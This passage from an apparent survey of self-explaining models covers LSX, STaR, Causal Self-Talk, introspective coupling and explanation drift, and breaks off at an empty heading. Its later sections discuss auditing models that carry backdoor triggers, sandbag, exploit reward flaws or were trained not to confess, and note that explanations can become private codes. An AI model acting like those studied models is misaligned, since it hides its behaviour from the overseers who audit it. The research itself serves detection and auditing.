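eᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f_y/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the pixel's brightness, and the second factor is how fast the network's score for the correct class y rises as that pixel gets brighter. A pixel with brightness 0.8 and a rate of 0.5 gets a value of 0.4. The critic learns to predict each image's class from these maps alone. The learner then minimises its own classification error plus λ times the critic's error. Stammer and colleagues set λ to 100 or more to keep the learner from improving its predictions at the expense of the maps.

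In a second version, the learner proposes logical rules built from named concepts, such as "it is a bluebird if it has blue wings and is small". The critic, a program that checks rules against images, scores each rule by estimating how often it holds for the right class and subtracting how often it holds for the others. If "blue wings and small" holds for 90% of bluebirds and 20% of other birds, it scores 0.7. If "small" alone holds for 95% of bluebirds and 80% of other birds, it scores 0.15. The learner then trains to rely on the concepts in the highest-scoring rule for each class.

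In a third version, a model that handles images and text answers a question about a picture and writes several possible explanations. A language model picks the best one, and the learner trains to produce both the answer and that explanation.

### What the learner gained

Stammer and colleagues compared LSX with ordinary training on four image collections, using training sets of different sizes. The table gives accuracy on new images, averaged over five runs.

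| Images | Small set, ordinary | Small set, LSX | Full set, ordinary | Full set, LSX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 89.8% | 91.6% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| ChestMNIST (chest X-rays) | 58.7% | 61.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 (geometric objects) | 91.4% | 94.5% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| CUB-10 (birds) | 83.6% | 84.5% | 93.1% | 96.3% |

The average gain was 2.1 percentage points with the small sets (100 to 1,600 images) and 1.3 with the full sets. LSX was slightly worse on the full MNIST set. It was also worse with only 30 bird images (63.8% compared with 66.0%), probably because the critic chose poor rules and the learner had to follow them. The gain disappeared when the researchers replaced the MNIST critic with one that guessed at random, so it depended on the critic's feedback.

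The version with text raised accuracy on questions about pictures from 85.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 85.7%, but this came from a single run.

LSX also had some effect on shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In DecoyMNIST, each image has a grey patch in a corner whose shade matches the digit in the training data but not in the test data. In ColorMNIST, the shortcut is the digit's own colour, so every 9 in the training data might be purple. The researchers tried LSX with a critic that saw only images containing the shortcut, and then with one that saw images without it. To keep the comparison fair, they added the critic's images to the ordinary network's training data.

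| Images | Shortcut only, ordinary | Shortcut only, LSX | Clean images added, ordinary | Clean images added, LSX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST | 63.5% | 79.0% | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 86.0% | 90.9% | 91.2% | 95.6% |
| ColorMNIST | 59.3% | 57.6% | 87.2% | 46.0% |

The rise from 63.5% to 79.0% is large and hard to explain. A critic trained only on decoy images could do its task using just the shade of the patch, so its feedback gives the learner no reason to prefer the digit. Stammer and colleagues suggest that the feedback steers the learner towards more distinctive features, but they leave a proper theory to later work. The CLEVR-Hans3 results varied by about four points between runs in the shortcut-only setting, so that gain could be due to chance.

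On ColorMNIST, training on pixel maps cut accuracy from 87.2% to 46.0%, even though the critic saw clean images. A pixel map can show that the strokes of a 9 mattered, but not whether their shape or their colour did. An engineer therefore has to choose a form of explanation that can distinguish the right reason from the wrong one before using it in training.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers deleted parts of the input, as in the tests by DeYoung and colleagues. On MNIST, the effect of deleting the pixels marked important rose from −1.3 to 16.5 with LSX, while the effect of deleting the unimportant ones fell from 23.1 to −0.2. Both changes are improvements. On the birds, the first measure barely changed, from 64.5 to 64.6, and the second fell from 10.4 to 6.3. These results support the claim that the marked pixels affect the answer, but they call for the usual caution because deletion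 produces images unlike any the network trained on.

The method is slow, partly because the researchers had not optimised their code. One batch took about 0.71 seconds to go through the loop, compared with 0.003 seconds for ordinary training.

### Explanations that nobody reads

Two other methods use a network's explanations to improve its accuracy without showing them to anyone.

*Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2020) uses pixel maps to make the training labels less absolute. For a photograph of a cat, an ordinary label gives "cat" a probability of 1 and everything else 0. This method gives "cat" 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other classes, with more going to those whose maps are more similar to the map for "cat". If the only other classes are "dog" and "truck", with similarities of 0.5 and −0.5, "dog" gets 0.075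 and "truck" gets 0.025. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the method raised one network's accuracy from 90.3% to 91.2%. Dividing the 0.1 equally, a standard technique, gave 90.5%.

Hosseini and Xie (2020), in *Learning by Self-Explanation, with Application to Neural Architecture Search*, judged explanations by how well another network learned from them. Their explainer network finds the pixels that most affect its prediction, and an audience network trains on images that weight those pixels more heavily. The researchers then adjust the explainer's architecture to reduce both networks' errors. On CIFAR-100, an image set with 100 classes, this lowered the error of one architecture-search method from 17.5% to 15.2%. The explainer's error was 16.1% when they adjusted the architecture to reduce only the audience's error, and giving the audience's error too much weight made the explainer's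 error rise again.

Neither result shows that the explanations were true or readable. A map can help training simply because it records which classes the network tends to confuse, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the map is faithful.

### Letting people correct the explanation

A person can supply what the critic in the decoy experiment lacked, which is the knowledge that the grey patch is irrelevant. Ross and colleagues (2017) let people mark the parts of the input that should not matter, and added a penalty to the training loss:

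λ Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

A_d is 1 if a person marked input d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and p_k is the predicted probability of class k. The bracket measures how sensitive the predictions are to a small change in a marked input. If someone marks the corner patch and the sensitivity there is 3, the penalty is 9λ. The strokes of the digit are unmarked, so the network can depend on them without penalty.

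This penalty acts on the prediction, so the network can't satisfy it just by producing a better-looking map. However, it covers only small changes. A network that classed patches as "dark" or "light" could have zero sensitivity at every shade in the training data and still change its answer when a patch crossed the boundary. Replacing the patch with very different shades would reveal this.

Explanatory interactive learning, which Teso and Kersting introduced in 2019, collects such corrections by interacting with a user. The system picks an example and shows the user its prediction and explanation. If the prediction is right for the wrong reason, the user says which part of the example is irrelevant. The system can then make copies of the example with that part changed at random and the label kept the same, so that the part no longer predicts the label.

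A critic needs computing time but no human labour, and it measures only whether an explanation helps with the task. A person can reject a shortcut, but only if the explanations make it visible enough to notice. Someone looking at ColorMNIST maps, for example, would see the strokes of the digit highlighted and find nothing to correct. People may also mark a real cause as irrelevant because it looks strange. If an odd measurement in a hospital's records did predict an illness, rejecting it would make the model less accurate, even though its explanations would look more reasonable.

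### An agent that relies on its own messages

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, wanted an agent whose explanations affect what it does. They begin with five properties that a way of generating explanations should have:

- **Grounded:** the explanations use terms whose meaning people know.
- **Flexible:** the method can produce different forms, such as sentences or categories.
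- **Minimally interfering:** it has little effect on how the system trains or performs.
- **Scalable:** it works on a network of any size without much extra human effort.
- **Faithful:** the explanations describe the system accurately, and people can check this by intervening on them.

They argue that common methods each lack at least one of these. A concept bottleneck, for example, is grounded and faithful by design, but it interferes with the system and needs a lot of labelled data. A decoder, a small network that translates a system's activations into words, does well on the first four but is weaker on faithfulness, because it can report information that the system holds but never uses.

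Roy and colleagues found that feeding the decoder's message back into the agent as an input hardly helps. The agent's memory already contains everything in the message, so the agent can ignore it without losing information.

Causal Self-Talk removes this redundancy during training. At some moments, the researchers replace the agent's memory with an earlier version of it, while leaving the current message in place:

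m′ₜ₊₁ = f([xₜ₊₁, zₜ], mₑ)

Here xₜ₊₁ is what the agent observes next, zₜ is the message, mₑ is the earlier memory and m′ₜ₊₁ is the new memory. The agent can recover what it has learned since mₑ only by reading the message, so it learns to use the message.

There are three ways to train this. In the first, the agent keeps acting after the replacement, and reinforcement learning rewards it for doing well. The second trains the agent to rebuild the memory it would have had without the replacement, and the third trains it to act as it would have acted. The last two use recorded episodes, so the agent never has to act with a damaged memory.

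The test was a game called DaxDucks, set in five simulated rooms. The agent starts in the middle room, and each of the four outer rooms contains a duck with an invented name such as "dax" or "plork". An instruction names the duck to collect, and the agent has to enter a room and look at the duck there to read its name. After each attempt there is a 10% chance that the names change places, so a good agent remembers where each duck is and corrects its memory when it is wrong. The message either gives the rooms of all four ducks or states, in a sentence, the room of the duck the agent needs.

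Roy and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. The weaker test checked whether the agent went to the room its message named, and ordinary decoders did about as well on this as Causal Self-Talk. For the stronger test, they inserted a false message naming a random room and recorded how often the agent went there. Inserting a message cannot affect an agent with an ordinary decoder, and feeding the message back into the agent raised the rate only slightly above chance. All three kinds of Causal Self-Talk raised it substantially when the message covered all four ducks. When the messages were sentences, the reward-based version worked best, the version that imitates the agent's actions worked moderately well, and the version that rebuilds the agent's memory either failed or disrupted learning.

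People could also use the messages to steer the agent. When the names changed places on every attempt, the agent collected more reward if the researchers inserted messages with the correct rooms.

This is stronger evidence than a match between words and behaviour, because changing the words changed the behaviour. But the experiments always reset the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode, and a researcher had to reset it again for an inserted message to work properly. The result therefore shows that the agent relies on the message when its memory is gone. With its memory intact, it might find the duck without the message. The messages also describe only where the agent believes the ducks are, not its goals or plans.

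### Rewarding reasons that reach the right answer

STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues (2022), trains a language model on its own explanations. It needs questions with known answers and a few worked examples of reasoning.

1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer for each question.
2. The researchers keep the chains that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, they show it the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it.
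4. They fine-tune the original model on all the successful chains, with the hints removed from the questions, and repeat the process with the improved model.

The filter in the second step checks only the answer, so chains with bad reasoning can pass. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. It reasons soundly on 400 and gets them all right. On the other 600 its reasoning is unsound, but it picks the right option 150 times by luck. The filter would keep 550 chains, 27% of them with bad reasoning. The problem is smaller when answers are hard to guess, such as the result of a long calculation.

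Sound reasoning can also be unfaithful. A model may recognise the answer from a pattern in the question and write a textbook argument for it, and the filter will keep that argument. In the third step, the researchers know that the hint led the model to the answer, but they delete the hint and train the model on the remaining text as if the reasoning alone had produced the answer. In effect, each of these examples teaches the model to leave out a cause, which is the omission that the hint experiments measure.

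Training may also bring some improvement, because it favours chains of reasoning that help the model get the answer right. On problems the model can't solve without written steps, the answer therefore probably comes to depend on the text.

Later methods select chains differently. V-STaR (2024) uses both successful and failed chains to train a second model, which learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and choose among several attempts. Quiet-STaR (2024) has the model write short hidden thoughts throughout ordinary text and rewards those that make the following words easier to predict. Neither method directly rewards the model for describing its computation accurately. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models trained with outcome rewards disclosed their use of hints more often at first, but the rate then levelled off. This suggests that faithfulness improves a little as a side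 effect and then stops improving.

### When a useful explanation becomes a code

If training rewards an explanation for being useful to another network, the two networks may develop a private code. This problem resembles the selectors that signal a verdict through the words they choose and the concept values that leak information.

Stammer and colleagues tested Learning by Self-Explaining (LSX) by training a simple linear model to predict an image's class from the learner's explanation map. On MNIST, the linear model was 12.3% accurate with maps from an ordinary network and 99.9% accurate with maps from LSX. They interpret this as a sign that the LSX maps show what matters for the task, but other interpretations are hard to rule out.

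In the chest X-ray result, some of the information in the maps may instead come from the label. The linear model reached 99.9%, but the learner classified only 63.4% of new X-rays correctly, and a map is unlikely to contain that much more information about the class than the learner could find in the image. The formula for the map uses the score of the correct class, so the learner could have learned to give each class's map a recognisable pattern, regardless of what the X-ray looked like. Alternatively, the maps may have come from images the learner had trained on, where its accuracy would be higher.

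To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could take a picture of a 3, compute the map for the class "8", and give the map to the critic. If the critic answers "8", the map mainly reflects the class the researcher chose.

In the deletion tests, the pixels marked on the LSX maps did affect the learner's answers, which is evidence that the maps are not purely a code for the critic. But a map can highlight pixels that matter and also contain a pattern that only the critic uses.

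The evidence on written explanations is also mixed. Lanham and colleagues' rewording test is evidence against a hidden code in the exact wording, but training had not put that model's reasoning under the kind of pressure that LSX applies. The natural language autoencoders were trained under such pressure, and their descriptions still worked after translation. However, the autoencoder that started from deliberately false descriptions shows that a description can work well for another network and still be wrong.

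Designers can make a code less likely by fixing what the explanation's terms mean. In the version of LSX with logical rules, the critic checks each rule against the images and doesn't adapt to the learner, so "blue wings" has to describe birds with blue wings. In the version with text, the critic is a language model already trained on ordinary English. A code would be of little use with this critic, although the critic might well rate a plausible explanation above a true one.

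Causal Self-Talk trains the agent's messages to match the ducks' actual locations. In DaxDucks, accurate messages also help the agent earn the most reward. Roy and colleagues warn that accuracy and reward may not always go together. For example, if a door sometimes blocked the way to the blue room and the messages had no word for a door, the agent might collect more reward by sometimes using "red" to mean "blue, but go through the red room". Whether it learned to do this would depend on how heavily training penalised naming the wrong room.

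## Keeping explanations accurate while the model changes

Training a model to explain itself can make its explanations outdated, because the same weights produce both its explanations and its answers. Fine-tuning the model on explanations of its recorded behaviour also changes some of its answers, so by the end of training the labels describe an earlier checkpoint.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the model they wanted to explain, but a developer who wants a single model to both decide and explain can't do that. The problem also affects anyone who fine-tunes a self-explaining model for a new task or retrains it on newer data.

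### A stale explanation and a current one

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with the hint "A". It follows the hint before explanation training but ignores it afterward.

| | Answer with hint | Answer without hint | True explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | A | B | Without the hint, the answer would change to B |
| After training | B | B | Without the hint, the answer would still be B |

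The explanation in the top row was the training label. If the trained model repeats it, the explanation is stale, because it was true only of the old model. In the reverse case, which is more dangerous, a model that used to ignore hints might start following them while still outputting the explanation that they make no difference.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a surprising result. Under some conditions, a model trained only on the old explanations mostly gives the current ones.

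### Training on old labels

Their method has four steps:

1. Run the original model on each input with and without a cue, such as the hint, and write the explanation that matches what it did.
2. Fine-tune the model on these explanations, with a penalty for moving away from its original answers.
3. Run the trained model with and without the cue on inputs kept out of training, and write the explanations that match its current behaviour.
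4. Ask the trained model how its answer would change without the cue. Compare its reply with the explanations for the old behaviour and for the new.

Training in the second step minimises this loss:

L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))]

The first term is the same kind of loss that Li and colleagues used, with e as the old explanation and q as the question about the cue. In the second term, p₀ is the original model's probability of answer y for input x, and p is the current model's. KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. If the original model gave A 80% and B 20%, and the current model gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.19. It is 0 if the probabilities haven't changed. The weight λ, normally 1, scales the penalty.

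Neither term rewards the model for describing its new behaviour. One rewards the old explanations and the other rewards the old answers.

Guo and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on three tasks, training a separate model for each. The last column covers only cases where the old and new behaviour required different explanations.

| Task | Cue | Decision | Explanations that matched the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
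| Exam questions | A hint naming an answer | Which option to choose | 79% |
| Stories from a Reddit forum | An instruction that frames the story | Whether the writer was in the wrong | 82% |
| Harmless and harmful requests | A description of the user's role | Whether to refuse | 63% |

Refusal has the weakest result. It is also the hardest task, because a second language model has to judge from each free-form response whether the first model refused.

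To see how these percentages affect overall accuracy, suppose the same explanation is correct for both the old and new behaviour on 80 of 100 questions, and the model gets 72 of those right. On the other 20, 16 of its explanations match the new behaviour and 4 match the old. Its explanations are then 88% accurate for its current behaviour and 76% accurate for its old behaviour. The actual scores on the exam questions were close to this, at about 88% and 78.5%. The untrained model, given a few worked examples, scored between 14% and 18% on the three tasks.

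The effect disappeared in models trained without the penalty. They described their old behaviour better than their current behaviour, which had also changed more than it did in models with the penalty. During training on the exam questions, the model with the penalty kept both of its original answers, with and without the hint, about 86% of the time, compared with about 54% for the model without it.

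To test whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the answers and explanations of the model they had already trained. The copy explained that model correctly 78.5% of the time, well below the 88% the model achieved when explaining itself.

This comparison includes a closely related model, which Li and colleagues' hint experiment lacked. The copy started from the same weights and learned from the trained model's own behaviour, but still did worse. This is good evidence of privileged access, though only on one task.

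### Where answers and explanations meet

Guo and colleagues suspect that the model learns to reuse the computation behind its answer when it reports on that answer. If so, the report would change along with the answer, without new labels.

They tested this idea with activation patching. They chose pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one question but not the other. They then copied activations from one question into the other, at one layer and one position in the text at a time. They did this once while the model was answering and once while it was explaining, and measured how far each output moved:

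NLD = (patched score − target score) / (source score − target score)

NLD stands for normalised logit difference, and a logit is the raw score a model gives a possible output. The source is the question that supplied the activations, and the target is the question that received them. If a score is 2 for the target, 10 for the source and 5 after patching, the NLD is (5 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 3/8. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source's output.

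Where a patch changed the answer, it also tended to change the explanation. The correlation was 0.89 for the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 for the model trained without it, and 0.20 for the original model.

Some correlation is unsurprising, because the question about the hint contains the whole exam question, so a patch that disrupts how the model processes the exam question could affect both outputs. That alone can't explain why the correlation is so much higher after training with the penalty.

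The explanation has to state what the model would answer without the hint, so Guo and colleagues also compared the effects of patching on the explanation with the effects on that answer. They found a clear correlation when they copied from a question where the hint mattered into one where it didn't, but none in the other direction. They don't explain this difference. This test was noisier because the two inputs no longer shared the text being patched.

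### What makes the effect appear

Several experiments support the researchers' main hypothesis that the training labels have to stay mostly true of the model as it changes. A very small penalty (λ ≈ 0.005) was enough to keep the model's behaviour near the labels and produce the effect.

In another experiment, they rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. The effect appeared when at least 70% of the labels were right. At 60% or below, the explanations described both the old and the new behaviour poorly. The model kept only about half of its original behaviour throughout, so closeness to the labels seems to matter more than closeness to the original model.

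The labels can also come from a different model. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's behaviour while penalising changes to Qwen's own answers. Qwen's explanations matched its own current behaviour better than Llama's, but using labels from Llama reduced accuracy from 88% to 69%.

The two models' true explanations agreed on only 53% of the questions, below the 70% threshold. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the relabelling experiment used five times the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At the usual rate, wrong labels had done too little damage to reveal a threshold. A developer should therefore not treat 70% as a general safety margin.

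Varying the learning rate also produced the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. Guo and colleagues tried six rates between 0.000005 and 0.0001. Higher rates moved the model further from its original behaviour and made more of the labels false. This should have narrowed the gap between accuracy on new and old behaviour, but the gap grew. At the lowest rate, where the labels stayed most accurate, there was no gap.

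A test with LoRA gave more evidence that something else is involved. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Behaviour changed at every rank the researchers tried, but the effect appeared only at ranks of 96 and above. They conclude that several factors probably interact and that their account is incomplete.

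At high learning rates, the explanations became less accurate about both old and new behaviour, but the gap between the two widened because accuracy on old behaviour fell faster. Developers should therefore judge a model by how accurately it explains its current behaviour, not by the size of the gap.

The basic result also held for four other models on the exam questions, including one with 32 billion parameters.

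### Adding other training

Because developers rarely train a model on explanations alone, Guo and colleagues added training data that changed the model's behaviour but came with no explanations.

In one experiment, the extra material was nonsense exam questions about invented subjects, so the model could only have learned the answers in training. It explained the effect of hints on these questions with 90.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.8% on new nonsense questions, where it usually followed the hints and had to predict which arbitrary answer it would have given without the hint. A second model, which had the explanation training but not the nonsense questions, could explain the first model's answers only at chance level.

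They also tried four more realistic mixtures. They combined the hint task with ordinary chat logs or unusually warm replies, which are known to make models more likely to agree with users. They combined the refusal task with general web text or blunt refusals. In all four cases, the explanations fitted the model's new behaviour better than its old one. They also fitted the new behaviour better than explanations from a model without the extra material did.

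Models trained on the two mixtures that the researchers checked mostly kept their general abilities. The exception was the model trained on refusals and web text, which scored about five percentage points lower on school mathematics problems and almost seven lower on a test of truthfulness.

If this holds more widely, a developer could ask a model about unintended changes during training without collecting new explanation labels. So far, each model has learned to answer only one kind of question about one kind of cue. The method also needs behaviour that varies. The user's role so rarely caused Qwen to refuse that the model never learned to report the cases in which it did.

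### Asking what fine-tuning changed

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may not know which cue to ask about. Their question is broader: what did the fine-tuning change?

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to answer it with a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They began by fine-tuning thousands of versions of one model, each with a known change. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these versions describe its own change. The loss is:

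L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | qᵢ, Mᵢ ⊕ A)

Here Mᵢ ⊕ A is version i with the adapter A attached, qᵢ is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and yᵢ is the true answer. Training updates only the adapter.

In one test, each version had a hidden topic that it brought up only after a secret code. When asked whether language models are smart, one version compared them to star basketball players if given the right code, but answered normally if given a wrong one. In a second test, each version had learned from 100 news stories based on a single headline, and the adapter had to make it state that headline.

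A language model scored the answers on a five-point scale. The table shows the averages for Qwen3-4B on versions that the adapter had not seen.

| Adapter | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter did very well on its own task but was almost useless on the other. The method was more flexible within the hidden-topic task, where it still scored above 4.5 when an invisible character replaced the secret code.

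But when Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three digits that trigger the behaviour, the adapters got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. The researchers suggest that naming a trigger may be harder because the model would have to work backwards from its own detector to an input that satisfies it. This is a serious gap for an auditor, because knowing that a model has a hidden interest in basketball is less useful without knowing when that interest will appear.

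Every test version had a hidden topic, so these scores don't show how an adapter would describe a model without one.

### Introspection adapters and false reports

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a wider range of behaviours. They fine-tuned 682 versions of the model in eight categories. Some versions gave wrong answers unless the user supplied a password, some played down fire risks, and some often mentioned tidal pools. They trained the main adapter on six of these categories.

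They also added a second stage of training to reduce invented reports. A judge scored the adapter's reports on versions it had not yet seen, and the adapter then learned to prefer the accurate reports.

They tested the adapters on models that other researchers had built in different ways:

| Models | Result |
|---|---|
| 56 models with hidden behaviours, trained not to confess | An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% with the next best tool |
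| 9 models trained to answer harmful requests written in code | A summary of the reports identified the problem 57.8% of the time, and at least once for 7 of the 9 models |
| 1 model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system | It admitted 16 of 52 behaviours, against 2 without the adapter |
| 2 models trained to hide their abilities | They claimed to be underperforming on purpose in 33.0% of responses, against 15.8% for comparable models that were not |

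These results are impressive for models trained not to disclose their problems, but the scoring was generous because the investigator in the top row could make ten guesses about each model and the summaries in the row below contained five. A single response is much less reliable. For the nine models trained with coded requests, between 7% and 28% of responses described the problem.

The reports also tended to miss the underlying cause. Those from the model that exploited its reward system never included its aim of scoring well, although that aim connected its many odd behaviours.

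False reports are the main obstacle to using the method. Suppose an auditor takes one response from each of 2,000 models, of which 100 hide their abilities. At the rates in the table, 33 of those 100 would report hiding them, but so would about 300 of the other 1,900. Only about one in ten of these reports would be correct. Asking each model many times would help if the errors were random, but it would help less if a particular model tended to repeat the same false report.

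Some errors clearly come from the adapter's training. Explanations from the two models that hid their abilities often included a password requirement, which the training examples had but these models did not. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter may have been responding to some other similarity between these models and the training examples. They had no harmless model of the same size to use as a control. They also report that an adapter attached to the original model often produces descriptions of behaviours from the training set that the model doesn't have.

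The choice of training examples can also make the reports miss harmful behaviour. When Shenoy and colleagues included versions of the model with harmless personalities in the training examples, average detection of one group of harmful behaviours fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suggest that the adapter had become biased towards reporting good behaviour.

An adapter's report is therefore best treated as a lead to investigate. If the reported problem is that a model gives bad medical advice to people who mention a certain drug, someone can test for that directly.

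### Changes that nobody intended

In all these experiments, someone chose a behaviour and trained it into the model. Fine-tuning also does damage by accident. For example, a customer-service model trained on ordinary conversations might become more willing to help with fraud, even though none of the conversations were about fraud.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied such side effects in 213 fine-tuned models from the public site Hugging Face. They gave 1,523 test prompts in 13 categories to each model and to the original it was fine-tuned from, and a judge scored every response from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with a harmful request. The label was the change in average score from the original to the fine-tuned model. For example, if the average score for fraud rose from 1.4 to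 2.1, the shift would be +0.7, and the right answer would be that the model had become riskier.

The researchers compared an ordinary adapter with a new design called DAIA. An ordinary adapter works from the input to each layer of the network. DAIA receives what the original weights produce and what the fine-tuning adds as two separate signals. When the researchers added the signals together first, the score on their hardest test fell from 32.5 to 17.5.

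The table shows how often each method correctly identified whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. "Most common" means always giving the most frequent answer in the training data. The probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input and can't produce explanations in words.

| Test | Original model | Most common | Probe | Ordinary adapter | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
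| New models, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| | Gemma3-12B | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Familiar models, new categories | Qwen3-14B | 43.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| | Gemma3-12B | 45.0% | 64.7% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| New models, new categories | Qwen3-14B | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| | Gemma3-12B | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

The bottom two rows are closest to what an auditor would face. DAIA's accuracy was eight points higher than always giving the most common answer on Qwen, but less than one point higher on Gemma. Its macro-F1 on Gemma, which gives the three answers equal weight, was 26.3, below the 31.3 for random guessing, so it was probably neglecting the rarer answers. Only about a tenth of the 213 models were in the test group, so small differences are hard to trust.

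Yoshida and colleagues concede that adapters have no clear practical advantage over the probe for classification alone. Their case for adapters depends more on written reports, which a probe can't produce. The fine-tuned models wrote better reports with either adapter than without one, and the best reports came from using DAIA. For now, running the safety tests on the model itself is the more dependable way to find such changes.

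### Measuring drift between checkpoints

Testing every explanation at every checkpoint takes a lot of work. An easier approach is to track how much the explanations change and investigate when they change a lot.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, does this for explanations that give each word in the input an importance score. He keeps a fixed set of inputs P and explains the model's decision on each one after every epoch, which is one full pass through the training data. The scores for each input are made positive and scaled to add up to 1. The drift for an input x at epoch t is

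d_t(x) = 1 − ρ(E_t(x), E_{t−1}(x))

where E_t(x) is the list of importance scores and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the words. The explanation drift for the whole model is the average over the fixed inputs:

D_t = (1/|P|) Σ d_t(x)

For the sentence "The plot is superb", the scores after one epoch might be 0.60 for "superb", 0.25 for "plot", 0.10 for "is" and 0.05 for "The". After the next epoch, "plot" might have 0.50 and "superb" 0.30, with the other two words still third and fourth. The top two words have swapped places, which gives a correlation of 0.8 and a drift of 0.2.

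Because the measure uses only the order, it can miss large changes. If "superb" fell from 0.60 to 0.30 but stayed just ahead of "plot" at 0.29, and the other words kept the same rank, the drift would be 0.

Dhayalkar also proposes treating a model's reasons as settled at the earliest epoch t for which the average of the drift values D_t and D_{t+1} is no higher than the median drift of the whole run. When he fine-tuned two small language models on two classification tasks for five epochs, this point came at epoch 3 in every run, and accuracy changed little afterwards.

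That regularity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula guarantees it for any steadily falling curve. Suppose the drift from epoch 2 to epoch 5 is 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The median is 0.25, the first and second values average 0.35, and the second and third average 0.25, so the formula gives epoch 3. Drifts of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 also give epoch 3, although the explanations are still changing a great deal. A fixed threshold, chosen before training, would avoid this problem.

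Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, convert drift into a score between 0 and 1:

ERI = 1 / (1 + drift)

A drift of 0.2 gives a score of about 0.83. One version of the index compares successive checkpoints, and others measure the effect of small changes in the input, duplicated information or shifts in the data.

### Why stable explanations may still be wrong

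A system that gave "the patient's age" as the reason for every decision would have no drift and a perfect ERI, however it actually made those decisions. Sengupta and colleagues present the index as a complement to tests of faithfulness.

A model's explanations can also settle while it relies on a bad reason. Dhayalkar demonstrated this by giving 80% of the training examples a marker that revealed the correct label. The marker's share of importance peaked near the point when the explanations settled. Accuracy on clean examples stayed fairly high, though it was lower than in the runs without markers. One model's best accuracy on a question-answering task was 84.6%, compared with 88.9% without markers. A developer looking only at the drift curve would have chosen a checkpoint close to when the model relied most on the marker.

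Drift in explanations is more informative when compared with changes in the model's answers. If the answers change and the explanations don't, the explanations may be out of date. If the explanations change and the answers don't, the model may be reaching the same answers for new reasons, or the explanation method may be unstable. If both change, the explanations may be accurately tracking the model, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments, or they may be wrong in a new way.

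### Explanations saved from an older model

Organisations often keep a model's explanations on file, for example to justify a blocked payment, and then replace the model. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) examines what happens to such explanations in fraud detection.

The detector was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags transactions that end up alone after only a few splits. A separate method calculated each feature's importance from those splits, so the explanations were post-hoc. Ozechi trained one detector on the earliest 60% of the transactions and four more on later periods. In each later period, between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had shifted significantly. Two tests found no sign that the relationship between the features and fraud had changed.

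To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced the five features that it ranked highest with typical values and measured how far the detector's score moved:

relative change = |new score − old score| / |old score|

If the score falls from 0.70 to 0.56, the change is 20%. A larger change means the explanation named features that mattered more to that detector.

Old explanations still named features that mattered to a retrained detector, but they were consistently less faithful than new ones made for it. The gap stayed about the same from one period to the next. Ozechi concludes that an explanation is specific to the model that produced it.

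The test covers only a small part of each explanation. In the original detector, the top five features accounted for about 18% of the total importance, and some 200 others shared the rest. The top five's share fell only from 18% to 17% as the data changed, so tracking how concentrated the importance was would have given little warning.

Explanations built from named concepts can go out of date in a less visible way, because a concept's name stays the same while its meaning shifts. Suppose a concept bottleneck model learns 200 species of bird and then 50 more. The new training could make its "red wing" concept respond to red backs as well, so an explanation that cites "red wing" would no longer reliably mean that the model had detected a red wing.

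One way to prevent this is to anchor each concept. For the concept "red wings", the developer keeps a set of photographs of birds with and without them, and penalises the network during later training if its values for that concept move away from the correct labels. The correct labels are safer targets than the old network's values, which would preserve its mistakes. Anchoring holds the concept steady only on pictures like those in the set, so the set should include difficult cases, such as a bird with a red back and brown wings.

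### A schedule of checks

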